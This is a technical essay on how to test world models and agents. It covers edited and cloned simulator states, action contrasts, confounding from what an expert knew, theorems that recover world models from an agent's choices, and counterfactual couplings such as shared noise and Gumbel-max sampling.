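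The same test for iron and a stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.67% of states, and a ripe plant had a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31%. The authors replaced the diamond with stone, which they note is not a neutral replacement because the agent can mine it too.

The test doesn't work for common stone. A state with stone and the wood pickaxe needed to mine it typically gets a lower value than one with stone and no pickaxe, because the extra inventory item lowers the value. The function may still have learned what the pickaxe is for, but its output is a single number that combines everything it has learned, so a strong effect can hide a weak one.

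### Setting a condition through a simulated history

In *MultiEcho* (September 2026), Zhu and Zhang change a physical condition in a simulator, such as the stiffness of a spring, and simulate the whole lead-up again rather than editing a state mid-episode. This keeps the history consistent from the first frame. They give the resulting 16-frame clip to a trained model with fixed weights and compare the output with that for a reference clip that differs only in that condition.

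Their main collection covers 24 conditions in nine simulated scenes, including collisions, bouncing balls, refraction and the spread of heat. Each condition takes ten values in each of 40 contexts, which differ in, for example, camera, colours and other physical settings. They test seven configurations of five released models. VideoSAUR and the Cosmos tokenizer only encode the clip. C-JEPA, LeWM and V-JEPA 2-AC also predict in feature space. The last two configurations use the video generator Cosmos3-Nano, one with an empty text prompt and one with a description of the scene and stronger guidance towards it.

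Two fits describe how a model responds. Both start from the model's outputs at a low, a reference and a high value of the condition, all in the same context. The *forward fit* predicts the model's complete output at other values in between. The *reverse fit* estimates the value that produced a given output. Zhu and Zhang score both with R², where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means the fit does no better than always guessing the training data's average. The table gives medians over the 24 conditions.

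| Output | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 0.344 | 0.208 |
| C-JEPA prediction | 0.363 | 0.455 |
| LeWM prediction | 0.742 | 0.760 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC prediction | 0.350 | 0.885 |
| Cosmos tokenizer | 0.439 | 0.986 |
| Cosmos video, empty prompt | 0.431 | 0.776 |
| Cosmos video, scene prompt | 0.410 | 0.530 |
| True next frame from the simulator | 0.469 | 0.972 |

The last row shows the true next frame for comparison. Its forward score is only 0.469, so a score near 0.4 does not mean that a model responds erratically. V-JEPA 2-AC has a low forward score and a high reverse one, so its output contains a good deal of information about the condition but changes in ways that are hard to predict from three points. In the heat scene, the direction in which its output changes typically turns by about 119 degrees from one step in the condition to the next.

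The choice of frame also affects what a tester can learn from an output. In the bouncing scene, the last input frame shows the ball touching the ground. The reverse fit cannot recover the ball's bounciness from that frame (R² of −0.089), but it can from the true frame that follows (0.966). A tester who recorded only the moment of contact might blame a model for missing information that the frame did not contain.

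### Averages that look more orderly than their parts

Zhu and Zhang also measure whether a larger change in a condition produces a larger change in the output, by correlating the distance between two values of the condition with the distance between the model's outputs. For C-JEPA and thermal diffusivity, which governs how fast heat spreads, the correlation is 0.861 if they first average the outputs over contexts. The median correlation within a single context is 0.186.

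The difference arises because C-JEPA's output moves in different directions in different contexts, and much of that movement cancels in the average. The averaged outputs keep only 8.2% of the squared separation found within contexts. The remaining separation is orderly, but it describes very little of what the model does in any one scene. Averaging doesn't always remove this much. For LeWM's predictions, the median correlation within contexts is 0.996, and averaging preserves 79.1% of the separation.

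In any test that sets states, a tester who edits a state in many episodes and reports only the average response may be describing an order that does not appear in any single episode. Also reporting the correlation within each episode takes no extra work.

### Regular, revealing and correct

A response can be regular, reveal the intervention or be physically correct, and it can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a model of the corridor always moves blue the wrong way, left after +1 and right after −1. Its response is regular and reveals the last action, but it is wrong whenever blue should move. A model that produced a different arbitrary pattern for each action would reveal the action without being regular. A model that moved blue one square to the right after either −1 or +1 would follow a simple rule, but its output would not show which of the two actions had occurred.

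To measure correctness, Zhu and Zhang compare the effect of an intervention in the model with its effect in the simulator. Let ΔT be the true difference between the changed branch and the reference branch, and ΔZ the difference in the model's predictions. The relative effect error is

e = ‖ΔZ − ΔT‖ / ‖ΔT‖

A model that predicts no effect at all has e = 1. If A is the size of the predicted effect divided by the size of the true one, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, then

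e² = (A − 1)² + 2A(1 − c)

The first term is the error in size and the second is the error in direction.

They measured e for spring stiffness, thermal diffusivity and gravity, halving the change on a logarithmic scale at each step. The largest change multiplied or divided the condition by about 1.22 and the smallest by about 1.013. For C-JEPA and LeWM, e stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 for every change, about what a model would score by predicting no effect. Both models predicted effects, but these were inaccurate. For the smallest change in diffusivity, the effect C-JEPA predicted was about a quarter of the correct size and had a cosine of 0 with the true effect.

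Those errors are systematic. When diffusivity changed by a factor of about 1.11, LeWM's response to heat was highly regular, since a fit to its own responses had a relative error of 0.096. But the response was almost entirely wrong, with an error of 0.973 against the true effect.

The Cosmos generator's results show that limited video precision can inflate the relative effect error when the change is small. With the empty prompt, the generator's error over the whole frame in the heat scene was 0.0070 at every size of change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The relative effect error rose from 0.499 at the largest change to 5.843 at the smallest, where the true effect was 0.00025, far below one step of an ordinary 8-bit image. A perfect prediction stored in that format would have had a relative effect error of 1.335, and nearly all of the generator's remaining error lies within one brightness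 step. The figure of 5.843 therefore reflects the precision of the video more than how well the model predicts heat. The corresponding figure with the scene prompt was 14.605, which rounding does not explain.

In a separate experiment, which they call an exact reset, Zhu and Zhang used a soft material that springs back after compression. The branches had the same positions and velocities when the prediction began but different damping, so only the earlier frames could show how the material would behave next. C-JEPA and V-JEPA 2-AC met the preset criteria for responding to visible compression, although their forward scores were low, at 0.125 and 0.031. A readout fixed beforehand, used to recover the material's future from their outputs, scored −0.066 for C-JEPA and 0.339 for V-JEPA 2-AC, against 0.817 for a benchmark based on the visual history. The clip contained the necessary information,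 but this readout did not recover enough of it from either model's output, and a different readout might have recovered more.

The results provide little evidence of how these models perform on familiar material, because Zhu and Zhang ran no control on scenes from the models' training domains. The tested version of LeWM, for example, was trained on a simulated robot arm. Zhu and Zhang also do not claim to have tested the strongest current systems.

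### How an edited state can mislead

Setting a state breaks correlations, often on purpose, as in Pong, but one edit can break several at once. If a tester moves red from square 4 to square 2, its distances from the left wall and from blue both change. A model that then mispredicts red might depend wrongly on either distance. Moving both bodies two squares to the left changes their distances from the wall but keeps the gap between them, so comparing the two edits helps to separate the explanations.

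An edit can also leave other variables out of date. Suppose the corridor program stores the gap between the bodies as well as their squares, and uses the gap to determine whether they are touching. If a tester moves red without updating the gap, the simulator's state becomes inconsistent and its "true" outcome is no longer a sound reference. Similarly, if an enemy's position comes from a timetable, the tester has to change the timetable or the enemy's place in it, as Witty and colleagues did when they moved an enemy along its own path. The safest procedure is to set the variables from which the program calculates the others, let it recalculate the rest, and read the state back one step later.

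As with cloning, the model's memory has to match the simulator, but after an edit the memory still holds the old state. Suppose a world model receives only pictures of the corridor. Red has just moved from square 5 to square 4 after the action −1, and blue is on square 7. The tester then sets red to square 7. In the pictures, red appears to have jumped from 5 to 7, which only the action +1 with a gust can cause. A model that has learned the rules exactly therefore predicts that blue will move to square 8. The simulator still has −1 as the last action and moves blue to square 6, so the model fails the test.

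The same thing can happen to an agent that receives several recent frames at once, because the older frames still show the state before the edit. Witty and colleagues avoided this conflict by making their edits before play began. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits on agents with memory.

### Better ways to set a state

The tester can avoid a contradictory memory by setting the state through a consistent history. In the corridor, the tester can start an episode further to the right, so that red reaches square 7 from square 8 under the action −1, and show the model every frame. The last action is then the same in the pictures and the simulator, so a perfect model predicts blue correctly. However, the two branches now differ in their whole history as well as in their present state. To test whether only the present state matters, the tester needs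 histories that end in matching states, as in the exact reset.

If a model fails on states set to values that normal play cannot reach, the tester should also set reachable states and check whether it fails on those. The most direct control is to reach the same state twice, once by normal play and once by editing. If the model predicts well after normal play and badly after the edit, the fault probably lies in the edit. Training a new model on the edited condition, as Witty and colleagues did with agents, shows whether the condition can be learned.

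The result of setting a state to a chosen value applies only to the range of values tested. The fits in *MultiEcho* cover values between the low and high reference points, and the effect errors changed greatly with the size of the intervention. Sinha's *MapShift*, a benchmark for agents that explore an environment before it changes, includes several levels of severity for each type of change. The changes can affect distances, the connections between places, the dynamics or the meaning of objects. Automatic checks confirm that each edit changed what it should and preserved the rest.

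In a diagnostic comparison, updating beliefs had a much larger measured advantage in the changed environment than in the original one. The advantage was 0.304 versus 0.102 after a change in connections, and 0.724 versus 0.102 after a change in meaning.

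## Simulating an action that was not taken

Most of the predictions a planner requests from a world model concern actions that nobody will carry out. A robot's planner may compare eight ways of pushing a cup and use one, so ordinary operation checks at most one prediction in eight. The *action contrast*, the difference between two actions' outcomes from the same state, makes it possible to test the comparison itself. For a state s and actions a and a′, it is

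Δ = Y(s, a) − Y(s, a′)

Y(s, a) is the outcome a stated number of steps after action a is taken in state s, such as red's square in the corridor. The tester computes Δ once from cloned branches of the reference simulator and once from the model's predictions, starting from a matching hidden state. The model passes if the two values agree across many states. If the outcomes are random, Y is an average over many runs, because the question is interventional.

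### Small errors and a wrong contrast

Let e and e′ be the errors of the model's two predictions. The error of the contrast is e − e′, and its square is

(e − e′)² = e² + e′² − 2ee′

If a model makes the same error in both predictions, the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. For example, a model that always puts red one square too far to the right still predicts every contrast correctly. Errors of opposite sign add up instead, and the combined error can be as large as the contrast itself.

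Suppose a car covers 30 metres in the next second if the driver coasts and 28 if the driver brakes. A model that predicts 29 metres in both cases is wrong by less than 4% each time. But it predicts no difference between the two actions, when the true difference is 2 metres, so it's useless for deciding whether to brake.

A low average error can also hide a very large error on a rarely chosen action. Take the corridor without gusts, and let the policy move red right 95% of the time and left 5% of the time. Consider a model that ignores its action input. To minimise its mean squared error, it predicts the average movement:

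0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9 squares to the right

Its squared error is 0.1² = 0.01 when red moves right and 1.9² = 3.61 when red moves left. On recorded data the average is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 3.61 = 0.19

Its predicted contrast between right and left is 0, and the true contrast is 2 squares.

If the policy moves right with probability p, the best action-blind model has an error of 4p(1 − p), which falls to about 0.04 at p = 0.99. The error shrinks as the policy becomes more repetitive, even though the model has still learned nothing about the action. Reporting the error separately for each action would expose the fault, since the error on left moves is 3.61 at p = 0.95.

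The same arithmetic may explain why training can produce such models. At p = 0.95, a model that starts using its action input can lower its error by at most 0.19. In a video model, where the loss covers every pixel, including foliage and shadows, that gain may be a tiny part of the total loss.

### When the policy knew something

A model can use its action input, train on many examples of every action, and still mispredict the effects of imposed actions, because a recorded action can carry information about what the acting agent knew. The operator who feels gusts coming was one example. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) gives a cleaner one, with two boxes, a prize and a frog.

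1. Chance puts the prize in box 1 or box 2 with equal probability, and the frog in the other.
2. An expert learns where the prize is and opens that box.
3. The recording shows which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert had learned.

In these recordings the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A model trained on them therefore gives P(prize | box 1 opened) = 1. This is correct as a prediction about the expert, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

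When the model is used to choose a box, it gives the two boxes equal probability, so a program draws one at random, say box 1, and feeds that choice back to the model as if the expert had made it. The expert would open box 1 only if the prize were there, so the model predicts the prize with certainty. It would have done the same for box 2. The correct probability is 1/2, because the random draw doesn't depend on where the prize is.

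The remedy is to treat the system's own action as an intervention. Write c for the box that holds the prize. An imposed choice is no evidence about c, so P(c | do(box 1)) stays at 1/2 for each arrangement, and

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The 0 in this sum is the chance of finding the prize in box 1 when it is in box 2. No recording shows that case, so the 0 has to come from the rules of the game. If the expert errs 10% of the time, the recordings include every combination of box and arrangement. But the confounding remains, so the recordings give P(prize | box 1 opened) = 0.9, while the right answer for someone who opens a box at random is still 1/2.

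An action contrast between the two boxes would miss this fault, because the confounded model predicts 1 − 1 = 0 and the correct one predicts ½ − ½ = 0. Adding a third option with a sure payoff of 0.6 prizes would expose it. The confounded model predicts that opening a box yields 0.4 prizes more than the sure payoff, when it actually yields 0.1 fewer on average. Testers should therefore check the individual predictions and also contrast actions that the policy's private information affects differently.

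Ortega and colleagues also simulated an agent that imitates a noisy expert on a slot machine with several arms, without knowing, as the expert does, which arm is best. They ran it three times for 20 rounds with its past actions treated as evidence, and three times with them treated as interventions. When the actions were treated as evidence, one run chose the same wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, another mostly chose a different wrong arm, and only one settled on the best. When they were treated as interventions, all three runs ended on the best arm. Six runs are too few to measure the effect reliably, but they illustrate how an agent that takes its first guess as a sign of expert knowledge will keep repeating that guess.

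These problems do not arise if the recordings contain everything the expert used, according to the first condition in *WhatIf*. They also matter little if almost all of what the expert knew can be inferred from the observations.

In *Causally correct partial models for reinforcement learning*, Rezende and colleagues (2020) consider world models that predict only part of what the agent observes, even though the policy may have acted on the rest. They propose that the model also predict a variable through which the unpredicted part influenced the action, such as the action the policy intended before random exploration replaced it.

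This works for the operator who intends −1 when a gust is due and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in one step out of ten, a random draw from the three actions replaces the intention. Call the intended action z. Once z is known, the action carried out gives no further information about the gust, so

P(r′ | r, do(a)) = Σ P(z | r) P(r′ | r, a, z), summed over z

For a = −1, red stays put if z = −1 (probability 1/4) and moves left if z = 0 (probability 3/4). The formula correctly gives a 75% chance of moving left. A model trained on the same recordings without z would learn that this chance is about 10%, because nearly every a = −1 in the data came with a gust.

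### Actions missing from the data

The random replacements do a second job in this example. Without them, −1 would never occur in calm air, and no formula could say what it does there. The reason is visible in the definition of the quantity a model has to learn:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(a, s′ | s) / P(a | s)

If the policy never chooses a in state s, the fraction is 0/0 and therefore undefined. For example, suppose two corridors are identical except that the action −1 on square 4 moves red left in one and does nothing in the other. If the policy never chooses −1 there, both corridors produce the same recordings. The same training then produces the same model, which must be wrong about that action in at least one of the corridors.

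A neural network will still produce a prediction, usually by extending what it learned about −1 on other squares. In the corridor that prediction would be right, because the rule is the same away from the walls. But the recordings can't confirm that the rule also holds on this square. The same kind of assumption is riskier for a driving model if nobody in its data ever swerved at high speed.

Rare actions cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the gusts are restored and the data contain 1,000 steps from one square, 950 with +1 and 50 with −1 (left). The contrast estimated directly from these steps has a standard error of about 0.063 squares, nearly all of it from the 50 left moves. An even split would reduce it to 0.027. Sequences of rare actions are much rarer still. A policy that independently moves left 5% of the time produces three left moves in a row in about one of every 8,000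 three-step sequences. A model that receives the complete state can assemble a long sequence from single steps, but a model that has to infer hidden variables from the history may need examples of the sequence itself.

Ortega and colleagues point out, however, that more data does not remove confounding. Even if a dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and observations, what the expert knew still influenced which action went with which outcome. Choosing actions at random, independently of everything else, addresses both problems, but doing so on a public road would be too dangerous.

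### Ranking candidate actions from one state

Planning requires the model to rank candidate actions correctly, and a tester can check that ranking directly. *MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner for teams of agents. At each step, a fixed policy proposes eight sequences of joint actions. A world model predicts the total reward of each sequence, and the planner carries out the first action of the one with the highest predicted reward.

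They first tested the world model on 2,000 recorded snippets of play per setting, comparing the reward it predicted over eight steps with the reward the team earned. The average rank correlation over 29 settings was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the snippets started from different states, whereas the planner always chooses among actions from a single state.

They ran a second test on five tasks, with 64 starting states for each. They restored the simulator to the same state before each of the eight candidates, ran the candidate for eight steps and recorded its reward. The restored state included velocities, communication channels and cached distances for the particle-world tasks, actuator activations for the simulated ant robots, and step counters for both. Repeating a candidate from a restored state reproduced its reward bit for bit, so the simulator passed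 the strictest form of the same-action check.

The table shows the results and how much average return changed when the world model chose one of the eight candidates, compared with choosing one at random. In 2Ant and 4Ant, two and four agents, respectively, share control of one robot's joints.

| Task | Best candidate ranked first (chance: 12.5%) | Rank correlation within a state | Change in return over random choice |
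|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 42.2% | 0.584 | +64% |
| 2Ant | 31.2% | 0.290 | +28% |
| World | 26.6% | 0.254 | +1% |
| Tag | 25.0% | 0.240 | +1% |
| 4Ant | 12.5% | 0.220 | −5% |

On 4Ant, the model's rank correlation was 0.90 on recorded snippets, the highest of all the ant-robot settings, but only 0.22 when the candidates started from a shared state. In the shared-state test, it picked the best candidate in 8 of 64 states, exactly the number expected by chance.

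A likely explanation is that most of the variation in reward comes from the starting state. An ant robot that is already walking well will collect more reward over the next eight steps than one that has fallen over, almost regardless of how each moves its joints. A model can therefore rank such snippets correctly while predicting poorly which action is better. Comparing candidate actions from the same state removes this source of variation and leaves only the effect of the actions.

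The last column suggests that the same-state test measures something planners need, since the five tasks rank in the same order on correlation and gain. With only five tasks, and World and Tag practically tied, the agreement could be partly luck. The test is also hard because all eight candidates come from the same policy and may differ only slightly, so a model that fails it might still distinguish a good action from a terrible one.

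### Do video models follow their action input?

Video world models such as HY-WM1.5 generate a stream in short chunks and produce each chunk by removing noise in several passes. If the user changes direction after two of four passes, the half-finished chunk already reflects the old action. In *ActionSplice*, Taghavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to correct such chunks. To train and evaluate it, they built matched branches that share the text prompt, starting noise, earlier chunks and schedule, and differ only in the action. The reference branch discards the half-finished chunk and regenerates it under the new action.

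In 30 matched groups, people who did not know which method had produced a video judged whether it showed the new action. They also counted the frames before the first visible response.

| Method | New action visible | Frames before response |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old action until the next chunk | 20.0% | 15.37 |
| Switch the action input for the remaining passes | 83.3% | 8.90 |
| Switch it and correct the half-finished chunk | 96.7% | 1.07 |
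| Generate the chunk again | 100.0% | 0.00 |

The last row is good evidence that this model responds to its action input. The actions were moving forward, moving backward and turning left, which are among the easiest to see. The first row gives a rough idea of how often raters see an action that isn't there, since the chunk in that row never received the new action.

The second row shows that switching the input halfway through generation leaves traces of the old action in the unfinished frames, so to measure an action contrast, the two branches must differ from the first pass onwards. The study doesn't show that the response is correct, because it compares the response with the model's own rerun, not with a simulator. If the model moves the camera through a wall when told to move forward, both the raters and the comparison with the rerun would count that as success.

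Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, compare model predictions with a simulator. They study what they call counterfactual collapse, in which a model's predictions look plausible but are nearly the same for actions with different consequences. In one task, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden behind a screen. In another, it walks through a maze of identical-looking corridors. Two actions can produce closely matching images but leave the object or robot in different places.

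Zhou and Zhang had the model predict the results of two action sequences from the same history, and measured the distance between the predicted internal states. They took the true outcomes from the simulator. Their score, counterfactual separability, is the probability that the predicted states are further apart for a pair of sequences with different outcomes than for a pair with the same outcome. A model that ignored the actions would score 0.5. Five standard types of world model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on the pushing and maze tasks. A version trained to separate pairs with different outcomes scored 0.84 on pushing and 0.86 in the maze.

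The higher scores are unsurprising, since training used outcome labels from the same simulator. The improvement in planning is more convincing. Success rose from 65.1% for the best standard model to 74.6% on the pushing task, and from 67.3% to 78.9% in the maze. Across the five standard models, separability correlated with success at 0.94 or above, although better models may simply do better at everything. A model can also score well on separability by keeping two futures well apart, even if it is wrong about both. Zhou and Zhang trained all their models from scratch, so the figures may not apply to large video models.

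### Querying an agent that makes no predictions

Many agents learn by trial and error and have no component that outputs predictions. A tester can't query such an agent for an action contrast, but can set it tasks and observe its choices. Three groups of theorems describe what the tester can infer from those choices.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps performing well when someone changes its environment. They measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average score. Suppose an agent scores a point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on, and the lamp is on with a probability p that the tester doesn't know. The tester announces that, with probability q, somebody will switch the lamp off. The lamp will then be on with probability (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent changes its guess from "on" to "off"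 when this probability falls below 1/2. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, the tester can infer that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

Their proof uses such switching points to recover both the probabilities and the graph of which variable causes which, for nearly every environment that satisfies the assumptions. When the agent's regret is small but not zero, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. The agent has to know which change has occurred and respond well to a very large set of changes.

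For action contrasts, the crucial assumption is instead that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Guessing doesn't turn the lamp on or off. The theorem therefore concerns how the environment's variables affect one another and doesn't cover a robot or a game player, whose actions change the state.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover exactly that case. Their method offers the agent a choice between two goals. To find out how likely the action +1 is to take red from square 4 to square 6, which needs a gust, a tester could proceed as follows:

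1. Tell the agent to try +1 on square 4 twenty times, returning to the square in between.
2. Offer two ways to succeed. If the agent's opening move is −1, red must land on square 6 at most k times. If the opening move is +1, red must land there more than k times.
3. Record the opening move, then ask again with a different k.

With a true probability of 1/4, red lands on square 6 at most four times in twenty attempts with probability 0.41, and at most five times with probability 0.62. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 4 and on "at most k" from k = 5. From this switch, the tester can estimate the probability that the agent's policy implies for +1 on square 4, about 5 in 20 or 1/4, without anyone carrying out the twenty attempts. Repeating the procedure with another action gives a second probability, and the difference between the two is an action contrast.

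The theorem bounds the error of each recovered probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate, so its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For P = 1/4, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.061. With the same n and δ, it is 0.0045 for P = 0.001, which is more than four times the probability, so an agent can be competent in this sense and still be badly wrong about rare events. A separate theorem shows that nothing about the probabilities can be learned from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next step.

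The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that observes the full state and never randomises. Richens and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the bound useless, but the average error in the recovered probabilities was low and shrank roughly as 1/√n.

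The theorem is difficult to apply to a real agent because checking that δ is small requires knowing the best possible success rate, which depends on the probabilities the tester is trying to find. Richens and colleagues suggest assuming only that the agent acts consistently with some model of its own. The method then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate, and the tester can compare it with a reference simulator.

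The result also does not show whether the agent uses the recovered information to plan, or what the causal order is among variables at the same moment. If the state consists of two variables X and Y, the same transition probabilities usually fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X".

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. This proof can't work for δ of 1/2 or more, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals always reaches at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing.

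The agent may also see only part of the state, or none of it. This is possible because the theorem's goals refer to true states and set no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach square 4 and try +1 there as often as the goal requires, even if it doesn't notice. Only the first move requires judgement, and to choose it correctly the agent must act on the correct probability.

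The result is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. It can also fail if the goals refer to observations instead of states, because when every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

Nayebi (2026) is more cautious about partial observability in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. Different hidden dynamics can produce identical behaviour on every goal of limited length, so low regret doesn't in general reveal the underlying transitions. Low regret does require memory. If two histories call for clearly different bets about future observations, an agent that bets well on both must represent them differently. The two papers are consistent because Cifuentes sets goals about true states, while Nayebi sets tests about observations. A real agent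 that receives only camera images is closer to Nayebi's case.

For fully observed environments, Nayebi replaces the limit on the worst regret with a limit on the average regret over the test goals, which is much easier to measure. However, the guarantee then covers only the average error, which can be low even if the agent has a few transitions completely wrong. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses this with goals whose highest possible success rate depends on only one transition probability. Good performance on those goals is evidence that the agent has that transition right, even if it performs very badly elsewhere.

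Nayebi also proves that none of these methods can recover more than the interventional probabilities, even from an agent that is optimal on every test goal. In general, these probabilities do not determine how the outcomes of two actions are related in a single episode. In the corridor, a one-in-four chance of a gust is compatible with the same gust striking whichever way red moves, or with a separate gust for each action.

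## Holding chance events fixed across actions

A world model can give the right probability for every outcome of every action and still be wrong about what would have happened in a particular episode if the agent had acted differently. The probabilities describe each action separately, but an individual counterfactual compares the outcomes of two actions under the same chance events, and a recording contains only one of those outcomes.

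The standard calculation has three steps, which Pearl called abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the chance events from what happened.
2. Change the action and nothing else.
3. Predict again, using the inferred chance events.

In the earlier cloning example, a gust carried red from square 4 to square 6 on a right move, and with the same gust on a left move, red ended on square 4. The left-move result assumes that the gust would also have occurred had the move been left, which no recording can confirm.

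### Two corridors with identical recordings

Suppose the corridor program draws a new number U uniformly between 0 and 1 at each step and uses it to determine whether a gust strikes. Two versions of the program differ only in how they handle left moves.

| | Gust on a right move | Gust on a left move |
|---|---|---|
| First version | U below 1/4 | U below 1/4 |
| Second version | U below 1/4 | U above 3/4 |

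In both versions, a gust strikes one in four right moves and one in four left moves. Each step has its own U, so longer sequences also have the same probabilities in both versions, provided the policy has no access to U. No amount of recorded data can distinguish the two versions, and neither can an experiment that imposes actions at random.

In the episode where a right move met a gust, U was below 1/4. In the first version of the corridor, a left move would certainly have met a gust too, and red would have landed on square 4. In the second version, a left move meets a gust only when U is above 3/4, so it would have met none, and red would have landed on square 3. The same training on the same recordings produces the same world model for both versions, so its prediction of where the left move would have led is wrong in at least one of them.

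Even someone who knows the program can't always tell from the observed outcome what the other action would have led to. If the right move met no gust, U was between 1/4 and 1. A left move would also have met no gust in the first version, but in the second it would have met one with probability 1/3.

Frequencies sometimes narrow the range of possible answers. If gusts struck three moves in four, whichever way red moved, the two sets of U values would have to overlap, and at least two thirds of the gusts that struck right moves would also have struck if red had moved left. If gusts struck only one move in four, that share could be anything from none to all.

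### Why reusing the random seed is not enough

A model that generates random outcomes seems to let a tester hold chance events fixed. It turns random noise into a prediction, so the tester can store the noise from one branch and reuse it under another action. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes this for interactive video models. The two branches share the video generated so far and all future noise, and differ only in the actions. Ma, Shi and Xu call the first step of the counterfactual calculation exact, because the model generated the original video and the noise was stored.

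That is true of the model's own noise, but the same noise need not stand for the same gust under both actions. Suppose a model of the corridor generates a gust whenever its noise number u is below 1/4, for either action. If we replace u by 1 − u for left moves only, every prediction keeps its probability, because 1 − u is also uniform between 0 and 1, and the training loss doesn't change. But the model now generates a gust on a left move when u is above 3/4, so it has changed from the first version of the corridor to the second.

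*Counterfactual World Models* proves that two models can fit every recording equally well and still give different counterfactuals. Let T(a, u) be the outcome a model generates from noise u under action a, and let each outcome come from exactly one u. For each action, let G be any one-to-one relabelling of the noise that preserves its distribution, such as flipping the sign of bell-curve noise. The model T(a, G(u)) then fits every recording as well as the original. Its counterfactuals stay the same if all actions share one relabelling, but they can change if the relabelling differs between actions. A larger model or a better fit doesn't remove this ambiguity.

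Reusing noise is still useful for finding errors in a model. Ma and colleagues use a cloned simulator to find which parts of the image the change of action should affect, then measure how much the model's two branches differ elsewhere. With shared noise, a difference there is a model error, whereas with independent noise it could be ordinary variation. Their demonstration uses a small deterministic grid world, which has no chance events, so it doesn't test whether shared noise represents the same chance event in both branches.

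Reusing a seed can also fail because the random numbers no longer line up with the steps they were originally used for. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) asks how a language model's answer would have continued if one word had been different. Generation then restarts partway through the answer, so the same seed would apply the first random numbers to later words. The method therefore saves the random number generator's state at every word.

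Even when the random numbers are aligned, cloning a simulator and reusing them gives the answer for that simulator's program. The two corridor programs each give a definite answer, but the answers differ. This is fine if the program is the reference, as in most tests of world models. If the program stands in for real wind, its rule for gusts is an assumption.

### The Gumbel-max proposal

A rule that links the outcomes of different actions is called a coupling. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for a coupling that at least avoids strange answers. Their example of a strange answer has four possible outcomes:

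| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A common way to sample an outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the outcomes' probabilities, draw a uniform random number, and take the outcome whose segment contains it. Suppose the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and outcome 2 occurred, so the number was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same number falls in the segment for outcome 3. The counterfactual is therefore outcome 3, even though the alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3 instead, the counterfactual is outcome 4.

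Oberst and Sontag require what they call *counterfactual stability*: the outcome may change from i to j only if the alternative action raises the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. This rules out outcome 3 in the example. Their sampling rule has the property. It gives each outcome i a score

log pᵢ + gᵢ, where gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ)

and picks the outcome with the highest score. Here pᵢ is the outcome's probability, each uᵢ is a separate uniform random number, and gᵢ is called a Gumbel variable. Outcome i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. For a counterfactual, the calculation draws values of g that are consistent with the observed outcome, keeps them, and replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action. In the example, outcome 2 stays outcome 2 with probability 10/13 and becomes outcome 4 otherwise.

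Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish this rule from others with the same probabilities. The rule's counterfactuals also depend on how one describes the outcomes. If the corridor's outcomes are "gust" and "no gust", stability forces the same result under both actions, as in the first version. If the outcomes are red's squares, a right move from square 4 leads to 5 or 6 and a left move to 3 or 4. These pairs share no square, so they use separate Gumbel variables, and a gust on the right move gives no information about whether there would be one on the left move. Using one uniform number, with the squares ordered from left to right, would again give the same result under both actions. Ma and colleagues treat uniform numbers and Gumbel variables as equivalent, which is correct for the probabilities but not for the counterfactuals.

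Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's objection that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application and needs support from domain knowledge. The objection has less force in their own work because they apply stability to a language model's sampler, which they are free to define. When they changed a captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve and kept the same noise, the new version matched the original word for word at first, then diverged and ended happily. With fresh noise, it diverged after a few words. If nobody stored the noise, one can sample values that would have produced the text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does.

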